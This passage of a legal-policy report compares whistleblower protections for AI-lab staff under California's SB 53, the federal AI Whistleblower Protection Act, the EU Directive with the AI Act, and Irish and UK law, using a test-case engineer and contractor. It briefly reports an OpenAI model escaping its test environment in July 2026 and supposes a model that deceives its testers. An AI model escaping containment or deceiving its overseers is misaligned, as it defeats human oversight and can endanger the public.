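Industry groups wanted an even narrower law. In a joint letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that existing law already covered AI and set a clear standard, illegality. They wrote that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, so "specific and substantial danger" would mean different things to different people. They also claimed, incorrectly, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of danger to public health;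 its whistleblower section covers fraud. The other statute they cited, section 6310 of the Labor Code, concerns unsafe working conditions.

The industry's argument about clarity is stronger, but the amendments of September 2025 worked against clarity, because a rule that protected every worker would have been clearer than one that depends on who is "responsible" for "addressing" a risk. The best defence of the narrow scope is that safety staff can judge these dangers best, so their reports will be better informed. That might justify excluding marketing staff, but not a contract red-teamer who found the danger herself.

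### New York and Illinois

In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said New York's RAISE Act protected employees and contractors, with a $10,000 penalty for each breach, but its analysis linked to an earlier print of the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with text taken almost verbatim from SB 53, and the bill's sponsors resisted. The final deal took a different approach, and the San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that New York would rely on its existing law to protect AI workers. A lawyer should check this against the final text before the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

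Leaving whistleblowers out of the RAISE Act may have helped them, because section 740 of New York's Labor Law covers independent contractors and has no casualty threshold. It also protects employees who report breaches of the duties the RAISE Act creates for developers. But section 740 does not override nondisclosure agreements.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, may not follow California or New York on whistleblower protection, so its terms should be checked in the enacted text. Regardless of SB 315's terms, the Illinois Whistleblower Act applies to all industries and, since January 2025, has covered employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

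### The engineer and the contractor under SB 53

The San Francisco engineer tests models for dangerous capabilities at a large frontier developer, so she is very likely a covered employee. If her tests show that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, she probably has reasonable cause to report it, even without an estimate of the casualties. The company would argue that the same instructions are publicly available, so she should record what the model added to them. If the model helps a user build a conventional bomb or carry out a cyberattack that the user directs, SB 53 does not protect her for reporting it.

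If the danger qualifies, she can write to the state attorney general or a federal agency despite her nondisclosure agreement. She would not be protected if she told a journalist, and might not be if she wrote to a member of Congress. She could also use the anonymous channel, but her manager already knows her views and would probably guess who wrote the report. None of these steps would necessarily delay the release.

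If the company dismisses her, the temporary order could matter more than any other remedy, because a trial would come long after her visa deadline. A judge who found reasonable cause could order the company to take her back while the case continued. The $10,000 penalty equals only about 12 days of her salary.

The contractor ran the same tests and would have had protection under SB 1047. Under SB 53 he has one textual argument. The definition refers to "an employee" responsible for the risk without specifying whose, so he could claim to qualify through his job at the staffing firm. The Supreme Court accepted a similar reading of Sarbanes-Oxley in *Lawson*. But California's legislators deliberately removed contractors from the bill, and a court would probably give that great weight. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court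 that they are really its employees. The staffing firm is not a frontier developer, so section 1107.1 does not stop it from dismissing him.

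## The federal bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed, would protect AI workers in every state who report a danger, even if it breaks no law. California's SB 53 gives that protection only to a small group of workers in the state. The federal bill would also cover contractors, and it would not require the danger to meet a minimum number of casualties. Its sponsors have tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. A larger House package with its own whistleblower terms could override part of SB 53.

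### What the bill covers

The Senate bill, S. 1792, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work. The bill has no computing or revenue threshold, so it would apply to a hospital that uses AI software as well as to OpenAI. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu lead the House version, H.R. 3460, according to MeriTalk.

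The bill protects reports on two subjects:

- An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone obtain AI technology, by theft or otherwise. The technology must be about as capable as the best of its time.
- An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The danger can be to public safety, public health or national security.

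An employee can make a security report even if no law has been broken and no harm has occurred. A tester who finds a new model's weights on a badly protected server could report it the same day. But this category concerns people who might acquire the technology, so it does not fit a model that breaks out of its own test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. An employee who foresaw that escape would have had to report it as a danger or a breach of federal law.

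The clause on broken laws covers any federal violation "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI, which could be read to include unpaid overtime at an AI company. It does not cover violations of state law, so it does not protect a report that a developer has broken SB 53.

The bill also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A company could argue that the exclusion covers a chatbot inside office software, even if the chatbot runs on the model the tester is worried about. Congress could prevent this argument by stating that the exclusion never applies to the underlying model.

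The bill protects workers who report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe can act on the problem. SB 53, by contrast, leaves it unclear whether reports to members of Congress are protected. The federal bill also protects people who assist an official investigation, but not people who go to the press.

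### The "failure to appropriately respond" condition

Gitau and colleagues, writing in July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, want Congress to delete this condition. They know of no other federal whistleblower law that has it. In their view, a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

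They probably overstate the burden. The bill protects a report about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, and that standard should apply to the worker's view of the company's response as well as of the danger. Adding a superficial filter would not be enough to defeat the worker's claim if a sensible colleague could think the filter inadequate.

A more serious problem is that the bill might give the weakest protection to the first warning of a danger, which is usually the most useful one. Suppose a tester discovers on Monday that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent and tells her supervisor that afternoon. If the company dismisses her on Tuesday, its lawyers could argue that she reported a danger but not a failure to respond, because the company had only just learned of the danger.

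A court might refuse to read the bill that way. The condition is plausibly meant to discourage claims about dangers the company has already dealt with, but a standard based on danger alone would discourage most of those claims, since nobody can reasonably report a danger that she knows the company has removed.

### Complaints, lawsuits and deadlines

A worker who suffers retaliation must first complain to the Secretary of Labor, under the procedure in AIR21, the aviation whistleblower law. If the Secretary has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The Secretary or the court can also order any other appropriate remedy.

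A worker can sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after learning the key facts, but never after ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever of the two periods ends later, which is sensible because the ten-year limit would otherwise have no effect. These limits apply only to lawsuits. The worker must first file a complaint within 90 days, under the AIR21 rules that the bill adopts. A worker who relied on the six years and waited six months to complain might lose both the complaint and the lawsuit.

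The bill has a similar gap on the burden of proof. It applies AIR21's contributing factor standard to complaints but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not repeat it for lawsuits, so a company could argue that a jury should use a stricter test. Congress could settle each of these points with one added sentence.

No contract or company policy can waive a worker's rights under the bill, and an employer cannot require arbitration or mediation before the worker seeks relief. The bill has no clause overriding state law, so an engineer in California could rely on SB 53 as well.

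### What supporters want to change

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill, preferably with amendments.

| Question | Bill as introduced | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | Add people with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement |
| What may they report? | Security lapses, federal violations, and dangers the company has not properly addressed | Delete the response condition; add breaches of state AI laws |
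| To whom? | Agencies, Congress, and people inside the company | Add state regulators and, in some cases, the public |
| Despite which contracts? | No contract can waive the bill's rights | Make it unlawful to discourage reports through contracts, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does |
| With what remedy? | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Count equity as pay; add temporary orders, visa protection, fines and criminal penalties |

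The bills would also protect workers who help another whistleblower or refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful. If a company punished someone within 90 days of a report, the law would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise. California already has a similar presumption.

**Outside evaluators.** Developers often let independent organisations test a model before release, sometimes through an unpaid partnership. The bill would stop such an organisation from punishing an employee who blows the whistle, but it would not stop the developer from ending the partnership. Gitau and colleagues cite the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley as a warning. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases failed, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, and Congress amended the law in 2010.

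The gap is real, but the proposed amendment is worded too broadly. It would also protect a business customer that tries an unreleased model under a written agreement, so a developer that ended the customer's access might face a retaliation claim. Limiting the amendment to people who receive access for testing or evaluation would avoid this and still cover the researchers.

**Equity.** Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only cash as back pay, doubling it would roughly replace the cash and equity an engineer lost, with little or nothing extra.

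**Visas.** This amendment would make it retaliation to withdraw a worker's visa petition because of a protected report. A worker with credible evidence could be allowed to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. This would help many foreign staff at AI companies, because they would not have to win their case first.

**Penalties.** An individual could pay up to $10,000 per violation and a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with the $10,000 that California can impose. Managers who retaliated deliberately could also go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. Many reports under the bill would concern such dangers, so the five-year maximum might usually apply. Gitau and colleagues expect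 the threat to deter managers but lead to few prosecutions.

Gitau and colleagues want temporary orders that let a worker keep her job while her case continues. The bill may already allow this in part, because it uses AIR21's procedure, which lets the Labor Department order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, even if the employer objects.

**Going public.** A worker could go to the press if earlier reports had not led to adequate action, if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation. Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the United States, but the statute for federal employees protected part of Teresa Chambers's newspaper interview. The third condition needs tightening, because many frightened employees could honestly claim to meet it without trying any official channel.

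### Objections and delays

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they argued that employees, not regulators, had consistently been among the first to warn about new technologies. A year later, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the referral to Cassidy's committee as the latest action.

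Few opponents have argued publicly against S. 1792. The industry groups that opposed SB 53 argued that the law should protect only reports of illegal conduct. That objection applies more strongly to S. 1792 because the bill covers every employer that uses AI and sets no casualty threshold.

A related objection came up in September 2026, when the Republican senator John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Grassley's definition of AI could also cover that software, but his bill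 would only bar a hospital from punishing staff who reported a problem with it.

Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, but it is less clear who stopped Grassley's request later that month. Legal 500 reports Grassley's attempt but names no objector. A senator who objects to unanimous consent does not have to give a reason, and the bill stays where it was. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts two AI safety bills that Republican senators blocked in September. Those may be Kennedy's bill and one by the Democrat Mark Warner, which also met a Republican objection, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

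Wider negotiations were also going badly. On 29 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) doubted that senators would even introduce a joint AI safety bill before the November election.

### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so senators often try to attach to it proposals that would struggle to get a vote alone. Grassley and Coons did this in June 2026 with amendment 6115. Senators file many more amendments than they vote on, and negotiators from both chambers settle the final text, so a filed amendment may not become law.

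Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. They add that it improves on the bill by covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors and offers double back pay. Any real difference must therefore be in the details. A lawyer could compare the two definitions of "employer", which determine whether a developer may punish someone whom a staffing firm pays.

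By 1 December, Congress had not finished the defence bill, and it was still undecided whether the final version would include the whistleblower amendment. Lau and colleagues describe a campaign to add limits on chip exports to China, which both party leaders in the House supported.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, who leads the House whistleblower bill, also wrote the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their discussion draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

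The draft had its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues write that both the draft and Grassley's proposals include a reasonable-belief standard, protect reports made inside and outside the company, and bar advance arbitration agreements. They are more reserved about the draft than about Grassley's bill, calling it a step forward only "to an extent".

The draft was later split into separate bills, and its safety rules for frontier developers went into the FRONTIER Act. Saxena lists that bill's main duties as publishing information about models, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and accepting independent verification. Whistleblower protection is not on the list, so a lawyer should check the text of H.R. 9925 before assuming that it includes the draft's protections.

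### Would federal law override Labor Code 1107?

The draft would have overridden state laws on how companies develop AI models. This provision would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws would have stayed in force. Trahan's office expects the draft to replace SB 53, among other state laws.

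The final wording will determine whether this reaches section 1107, the whistleblower part of SB 53. California enacted the section as part of a frontier safety law, and it applies only to frontier developers, so a company could reasonably argue that it is not a law of general application. The engineer's lawyer could reply that it regulates how a company treats its staff, not how it builds models. Courts also hesitate to override state employment law unless Congress has made its intention clear. The engineer has the somewhat better argument, but she would have to win on this point before a court considered whether the company had retaliated against her.

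Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act would probably survive because they cover every industry. But section 1102.5 protects only reports of violations. If Congress overrode section 1107 without enacting federal whistleblower terms, a San Francisco engineer who wanted to report a danger that breaks no law would have less protection than she does now.

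Trahan's rewrite would override only less stringent state laws, but SB 53 is hard to classify under that test. Its casualty threshold makes it weaker than a plain danger standard, though its anonymous internal channel has no equivalent in Grassley's bill. A court that compared the laws as a whole might keep or discard section 1107 entirely, while one that compared them clause by clause might keep only parts of it. Congress could avoid the question by stating that the Act does not displace any state law protecting whistleblowers.

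### The next Congress

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that lapses on 3 January 2027. Grassley will then be in the minority and Coons in the majority.

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Their clearest promises so far are about investigations. Senator Ed Markey joked about how much paper their subpoenas would need, and other Democrats have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Trahan may advance the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

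Congressional investigations could lead more employees to give Congress information before any new law protects them. S. 1792 would cover employees who help with such an investigation, but for now many would have to rely on section 4712, which protects employees of federal contractors.

Even with their new majority, Senate Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster. Three Republicans sponsored S. 1792 in 2025. President Trump, who dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, could also veto a bill, and Democrats would need Republican votes in both chambers to override him.

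### The test case under S. 1792

The San Francisco engineer would have better protection under S. 1792 than under current law because she would not have to estimate casualties or match the danger to SB 53's list. Her evidence that the company failed to respond is that her manager has seen the results and the company still plans to release the model. The company would reply that it had considered her results and judged the safeguards adequate. The question would then be whether a reasonable person with her evidence could disagree.

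She could write to a federal agency or a member of Congress despite her nondisclosure agreement, but she would have no protection if she went to a journalist. If the company fired her and she won her job back after 18 months, it would owe her $900,000 in double back pay, plus interest. She could also ask for her $2 million in equity, though the bill does not mention equity.

Her visa would still be a serious problem, because she could not go to court until 180 days after complaining to the Labor Department, long after her 60-day deadline. The visa amendment might let her stay and work in the meantime.

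The contractor's staffing firm could not dismiss him for making a protected report. A claim against the developer would be harder, because it pays the firm, not him. He could argue that the developer is an employer because it pays its own staff, and that the bill bars an employer from punishing "a covered individual", whoever pays that person. The Supreme Court read similar wording broadly in *Lawson*, but he could not be sure of the same result. He would be safer if he also reported to an agency or Congress, because the bill protects internal reports only when they go to people who work for his own employer, and the developer's safety team might not qualify.

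S. 1792 has no clause extending it abroad, and US courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress provides otherwise. Employees in Dublin and London would therefore have to rely on Irish and British law.

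## The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

An AI developer's employee in Dublin can rely on three laws. An EU directive of 2019 sets minimum protections for whistleblowers in all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act writes these minimum protections into Irish law and also protects people who warn of dangers that break no rule.

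### How the Directive works

An EU directive binds member states rather than employers. Each state must transpose it, meaning write its terms into national law, and workers sue under that law. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum protections, so a state may protect more people or more kinds of report but not fewer.

The Directive protects employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone working under a contractor or supplier. It also protects former staff, job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for someone else's report. A freelance red-teamer is covered, and ending her contract early because she reported a breach counts as retaliation. An unpaid researcher whom a developer invites to test a model also has a good argument for protection, because the list is a minimum and the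 Directive does not require pay.

To be protected, a report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the Directive's listed areas, such as product safety or data protection. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. She can report reasonable suspicions, including about a breach that has not happened yet but is "very likely to occur". The breach may also be at another organisation that she deals with through her work.

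A whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months. They need not open this channel to contractors, who can still report to an authority. Authorities have the same deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases.

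The Directive also protects some disclosures to the press or the public, which neither SB 53 nor the main Senate bill does. A whistleblower may go public if she has reported to an authority, whether or not she reported internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She may go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

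Koivula and Koch, who work for two organisations that campaign on AI safety, suggest in their guide for whistleblowers that an unanswered internal report is enough to justify going public. But the Directive requires whistleblowers to report to an authority before going public, unless one of the urgent exceptions applies. An employee who waits three months for a reply from managers and then calls a journalist may therefore have no protection.

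Under the directive, a whistleblower does not break a nondisclosure agreement if she reasonably believes the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of law. No contract, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes, can waive her rights.

Under the Directive, a whistleblower has to prove only that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". If an AI developer dismissed a tester six months after her report and blamed poor performance, the developer would have to prove that reason from the start. In California, where a similar presumption lasts only 90 days, the tester would first have to show that the report played some part in her dismissal. The Directive also requires EU member states to provide full compensation and access to temporary court orders, although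 national law settles the details.

### What Article 87 changed

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. This matters because the Directive lists the EU laws it covers, and the AI Act is not on the list.

Before August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive protected AI workers only if they reported a breach of a law other than the AI Act. In the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, is quoted as saying that rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy and information security might already apply. A data engineer who found that her company had trained a model on medical records without a legal basis could have reported a breach of data protection law. But a colleague who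 found that the company had skipped a required evaluation of the same model had no equally clear route to protection.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argues that the AI Act is a product safety law, so the Directive covered it all along. The argument has some merit, but the Directive's annex lists specific product safety laws rather than product safety in general. The Commission took the narrower view. It told prospective whistleblowers that protection would not automatically apply before 2 August 2026, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026).

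This disagreement still affects some workers. Someone who reported an AI Act breach in May 2026 and lost her job in September would have to show that she reasonably believed in May that the Directive applied. A worker who has reported but not yet suffered retaliation can reduce the risk by reporting again.

### What counts as a breach now

A worker can report a breach of the AI Act only if the duty breached already applies, and the Act's duties start at different times. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main duties on high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in place. These models can do many different tasks and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The dates in the table come from Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, and McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

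| What the worker has found | When the duty applies | Can she report a breach of the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing documentation or risk work on a general-purpose model released since 2 August 2025 | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| The same failure on an older model | Generally from 2 August 2027 | Not yet, unless a breach is very likely when the duty starts |
| A system that manipulates people in a prohibited way | Already in force and enforceable | Yes |
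| A chatbot that passes itself off as human | Since 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| No machine-readable marks on AI-generated images | From 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market in August | Yes, once the date has passed |
| Poor testing of a high-risk system that ranks job applicants | From 2 December 2027 | Not yet, though privacy law may apply |
| Poor testing of high-risk AI inside a regulated product | From 2 August 2028 | Not yet, though product safety law may apply |

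The postponement therefore matters less to staff at frontier developers than to staff at companies that sell hiring software or medical equipment. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have extra duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control as examples. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

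An employee who reports that the weights of a model with systemic risk sit on a badly protected server is reporting a breach of the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so the Act covers many more models.

### Dangers that breach nothing

The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risks closes much of the gap in American protection for employees who report lawful dangers. A tester in San Francisco who finds that a model gives useful help with a nerve agent may have found a danger that breaks no law, but in the EU the same result may be evidence that the developer has breached this duty. The tester needs only reasonable grounds to believe there was a breach.

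Some dangers fall outside these protections. A tester may think a model's remaining risk is too high even though the developer has assessed it properly and reduced it as far as the Act requires. A smaller model may be dangerous without being subject to the Act's extra duties, and a company may release a model only outside the EU.

The most important exclusion is in Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. A model that escapes from its test environment, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, could do serious harm at that stage. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model.

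The Directive has wording that might help. A breach includes an act that is lawful on its face but would "defeat the object or the purpose" of EU rules. Koivula and Koch call this the spirit of the law and give attempts to get around the letter of it as the example. Three invented cases show how far the wording might stretch:

- **A false label.** A developer gives 2,000 business customers access to a new model but calls the arrangement a "research preview" to avoid the duties that come with release. This looks like evasion, and the wording fits it well. The release may also be a plain breach.
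- **Honest internal research.** A developer trains a model that deceives its testers, keeps it in the laboratory and tells nobody. The wording probably does not help, because the Act deliberately leaves such research alone. It is hard to defeat the purpose of rules that were never meant to apply.
- **A lawful but alarming release.** A developer has met every duty, and a tester believes that people will die anyway. She could argue that the whole Act aims to protect health and safety. But the Directive refers to the purpose of "the rules", so a court would probably ask which rule the company had undermined.

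The Directive uses almost the same phrase for corporate tax arrangements that secure an advantage the law did not intend. This suggests that its drafters were thinking of avoidance schemes rather than dangers that legislators had overlooked. The wording therefore narrows the gap in whistleblower protection when developers exploit definitions, but does little when a danger is unregulated.

The belief standard makes the phrase more useful than that reading suggests. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information falls within the Directive's scope, so a plausible argument about purpose could protect her even if a court later rejects it. Reporting in the second and third cases would still be risky until courts rule on how the phrase applies to the AI Act.

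### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened an online channel for people who work with the companies it supervises, including contractors and shareholders. According to Pingen, they can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The office aims to meet three deadlines:

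- seven working days to confirm that it has received the report;
- 14 working days to tell the whistleblower whether the case falls within its powers;
- three months to give feedback on what it has done, or six in exceptional cases.

A developer could release a model before the second deadline, which falls almost three weeks after the report. Wilson Sonsini notes that the office can demand access to a model, ask a company to withdraw one in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step, so an urgent warning may initially lead to a conversation with the company.

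Article 6(4) of the Directive protects reports to EU bodies under the same conditions as reports to national authorities, provided that national law implements this. This gives less reason for caution about reporting to EU bodies than Koivula and Koch suggest. They expect the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, which can pass a case on.

The larger risk is that the tool accepts reports that fall outside the Directive's protection. The AI Whistleblower Initiative quotes the Commission as welcoming information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, likewise lists harmful practices alongside suspected infringements. A worker could use the tool to report a lawful danger and then find that the Directive does not protect her.

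Her main safeguard would be secrecy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advised on the channel's policies, says that only three staff members receive reports and that they need the whistleblower's consent to share her identity with third parties. It also says that outsiders cannot check how well this works. As in California, secrecy would do little to protect her if only a few people had seen the test results.

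Outsiders also cannot tell whether anyone uses the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Neither the tool's page nor the Commission's August announcement that enforcement had begun gives any figures. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly statistics on reports to their own authorities, but this duty does not extend to the AI Office. A yearly count of reports and outcomes, like the one California's attorney general must publish, would fill the gap.

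### American employers and foreign contracts

The AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that put models on the EU market. An employee of an Irish subsidiary can therefore report a breach by its parent company in San Francisco, because the Directive also covers breaches at other organisations she deals with through work.

A whistleblower's protection depends on where she works and which law governs her contract. Koivula and Koch write that someone based in the EU is protected even if non-EU law governs her contract, and that someone based elsewhere is protected if the law of an EU country governs hers. The EU's general rules on contracts support the first claim. A company may choose Californian law for an employment contract in Dublin, but that choice can't remove protections that Irish law makes compulsory. The second claim is less certain, because a national statute may have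 its own territorial limits.

Employees of an American company's Irish subsidiary may have trouble collecting compensation. The subsidiary pays their salary, but the parent usually grants their shares. If the parent cancelled an employee's shares after they made a report, an Irish court could treat that as retaliation, since the Directive forbids retaliation in any form, including financial loss. The employee might then have to enforce the judgment in the United States against a company that relies on the terms of its Delaware share plan.

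A worker in California with an ordinary American contract can use the AI Office's tool, but the AI Whistleblower Initiative confirms that she gets no EU protection against retaliation. The Initiative suggests that she might qualify for protection under SEC rules if the company misled its shareholders, but she would have to report to the SEC separately.

California law offers little protection for reports to the AI Office. SB 53 does not list the office as a recipient, and section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of EU law. A San Francisco tester who sends her results to the AI Office could lose her job and be sued under her nondisclosure agreement, even if the office acts on her report.

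### National laws and the Commission's review

All 27 member states have now passed whistleblower laws, more than four years after the December 2021 deadline. None fully complies with the directive, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The Commission's July 2024 report found weaknesses in which breaches the laws cover, the conditions for protection, and the rules that shield whistleblowers from liability, according to JD Supra's summary. The Commission took states to court for passing their laws late, but by April 2026 it had taken no enforcement action over the laws' content.

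National whistleblower laws may also fail to cover breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch reported that member states had not yet added the Act to them. Article 87 adds little where national law already protects reports of any breach of law. Where national law copies the Directive's list, an employer could argue that the AI Act is missing from it. The worker would reply that Article 87 is part of an EU regulation, which applies without national legislation, and that courts should interpret national law consistently with it. The worker has the better argument but would have to test it in court.

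Ireland did not amend its whistleblower law for the AI Act. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a paper by the Irish parliament's researchers, lists the statutes that the government's AI bill would change, and the Protected Disclosures Act is not among them. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed into Law* (2026) confirms that the bill passed without amendment.

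Ireland has also been slow to name a recipient for reports about AI. Its law lists "prescribed persons", the regulators who can receive external reports in their fields. The Irish Statute Book's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026), dated 8 June, added regulators for gambling, retirement savings and the maritime area but none for AI. The new AI Office of Ireland opened at the end of July, so a lawyer should check for a later order.

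The Commission missed its 17 December 2025 deadline for reviewing the Directive. It held a public consultation from 28 January to 22 April 2026, according to PwC's *Whistleblower Protection Directive*. Campaigners worry that the review could weaken the law, and the Whistleblowing International Network's *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* calls for "delivery, not dilution". The EESC, which represents employers, workers and civil society, reports in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that many of the people it consulted found the Directive's scope too narrow, especially on workplace issues.

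The review could add the AI Act to the Directive's list of covered laws, which would remove the doubt about Article 87. The review is less likely to help with dangers that break no law. Under the Directive, the Commission is meant to consider covering further EU laws or areas, but a danger that no law addresses would still not be covered.

### The colleague in Dublin

In the test case, the engineer can name no law that the release would break, but her colleague in Dublin probably can. The model is new and very likely large enough for the systemic-risk duties to apply, and her tests suggest that the company has not reduced a serious risk, even though it followed its own framework. If the company plans to release the model in the EU, she can report a breach that is very likely to occur, even if none exists yet. Her weak point is that she has only a handful of test runs, and the company would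 argue that its safeguards meet the Act's standard.

She does not have to win that argument, because Irish law also protects reports of danger. The Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014) includes a past, present or likely danger to anyone's health or safety in its definition of wrongdoing. She must reasonably believe that her information tends to show such a danger. The Act sets no minimum number of casualties, and the danger need not be to staff. The company would say that an attack is improbable. She could answer that the test is whether people are likely to be endangered, which is easier to show than that they are likely to be harmed.

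Mondaq's *Whistleblowing Update* adds that it does not matter where the wrongdoing happens or which country's law it breaks. If the Californian parent broke SB 53, she could report the breach in Dublin. The Irish Act also covers contractors and agency workers, so a contractor in Dublin who ran the same tests would have similar protection.

Her safest recipient outside the company is probably the EU's AI Office. Section 7B of Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act, in the Law Reform Commission's revised text, covers disclosures to EU bodies. She should present her results as a likely breach of the AI Act as well as a danger, because the Directive protects reports to those bodies only if they concern breaches. She can also contact Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner. According to Koivula and Koch, the Commissioner's office will tell her before she reports whether her report would qualify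 for protection.

She might even be able to go to a journalist if the release were days away and the harm irreversible. The Directive would allow this if she reasonably believed there was a breach, but the Irish Act sets its own conditions for public disclosures, and she should take legal advice on them first. The Irish Act also protects disclosures to a legal adviser.

Her nondisclosure agreement would not prevent her from making a protected report. If the company then dismissed her, it would have to prove that it had another reason. Her greatest financial risk would be to any shares she held under the American parent's plan.

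## The United Kingdom and other countries

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where EU law no longer applies. British whistleblower law is two decades older than the EU Directive, and it protects workers who report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. Its main weakness for AI staff is that no official body is responsible for receiving their reports.

### What a worker may report

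The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added a new part to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which still contains the rules. A disclosure qualifies if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that her information tends to show one of these things, whether past, present or likely:

- a criminal offence;
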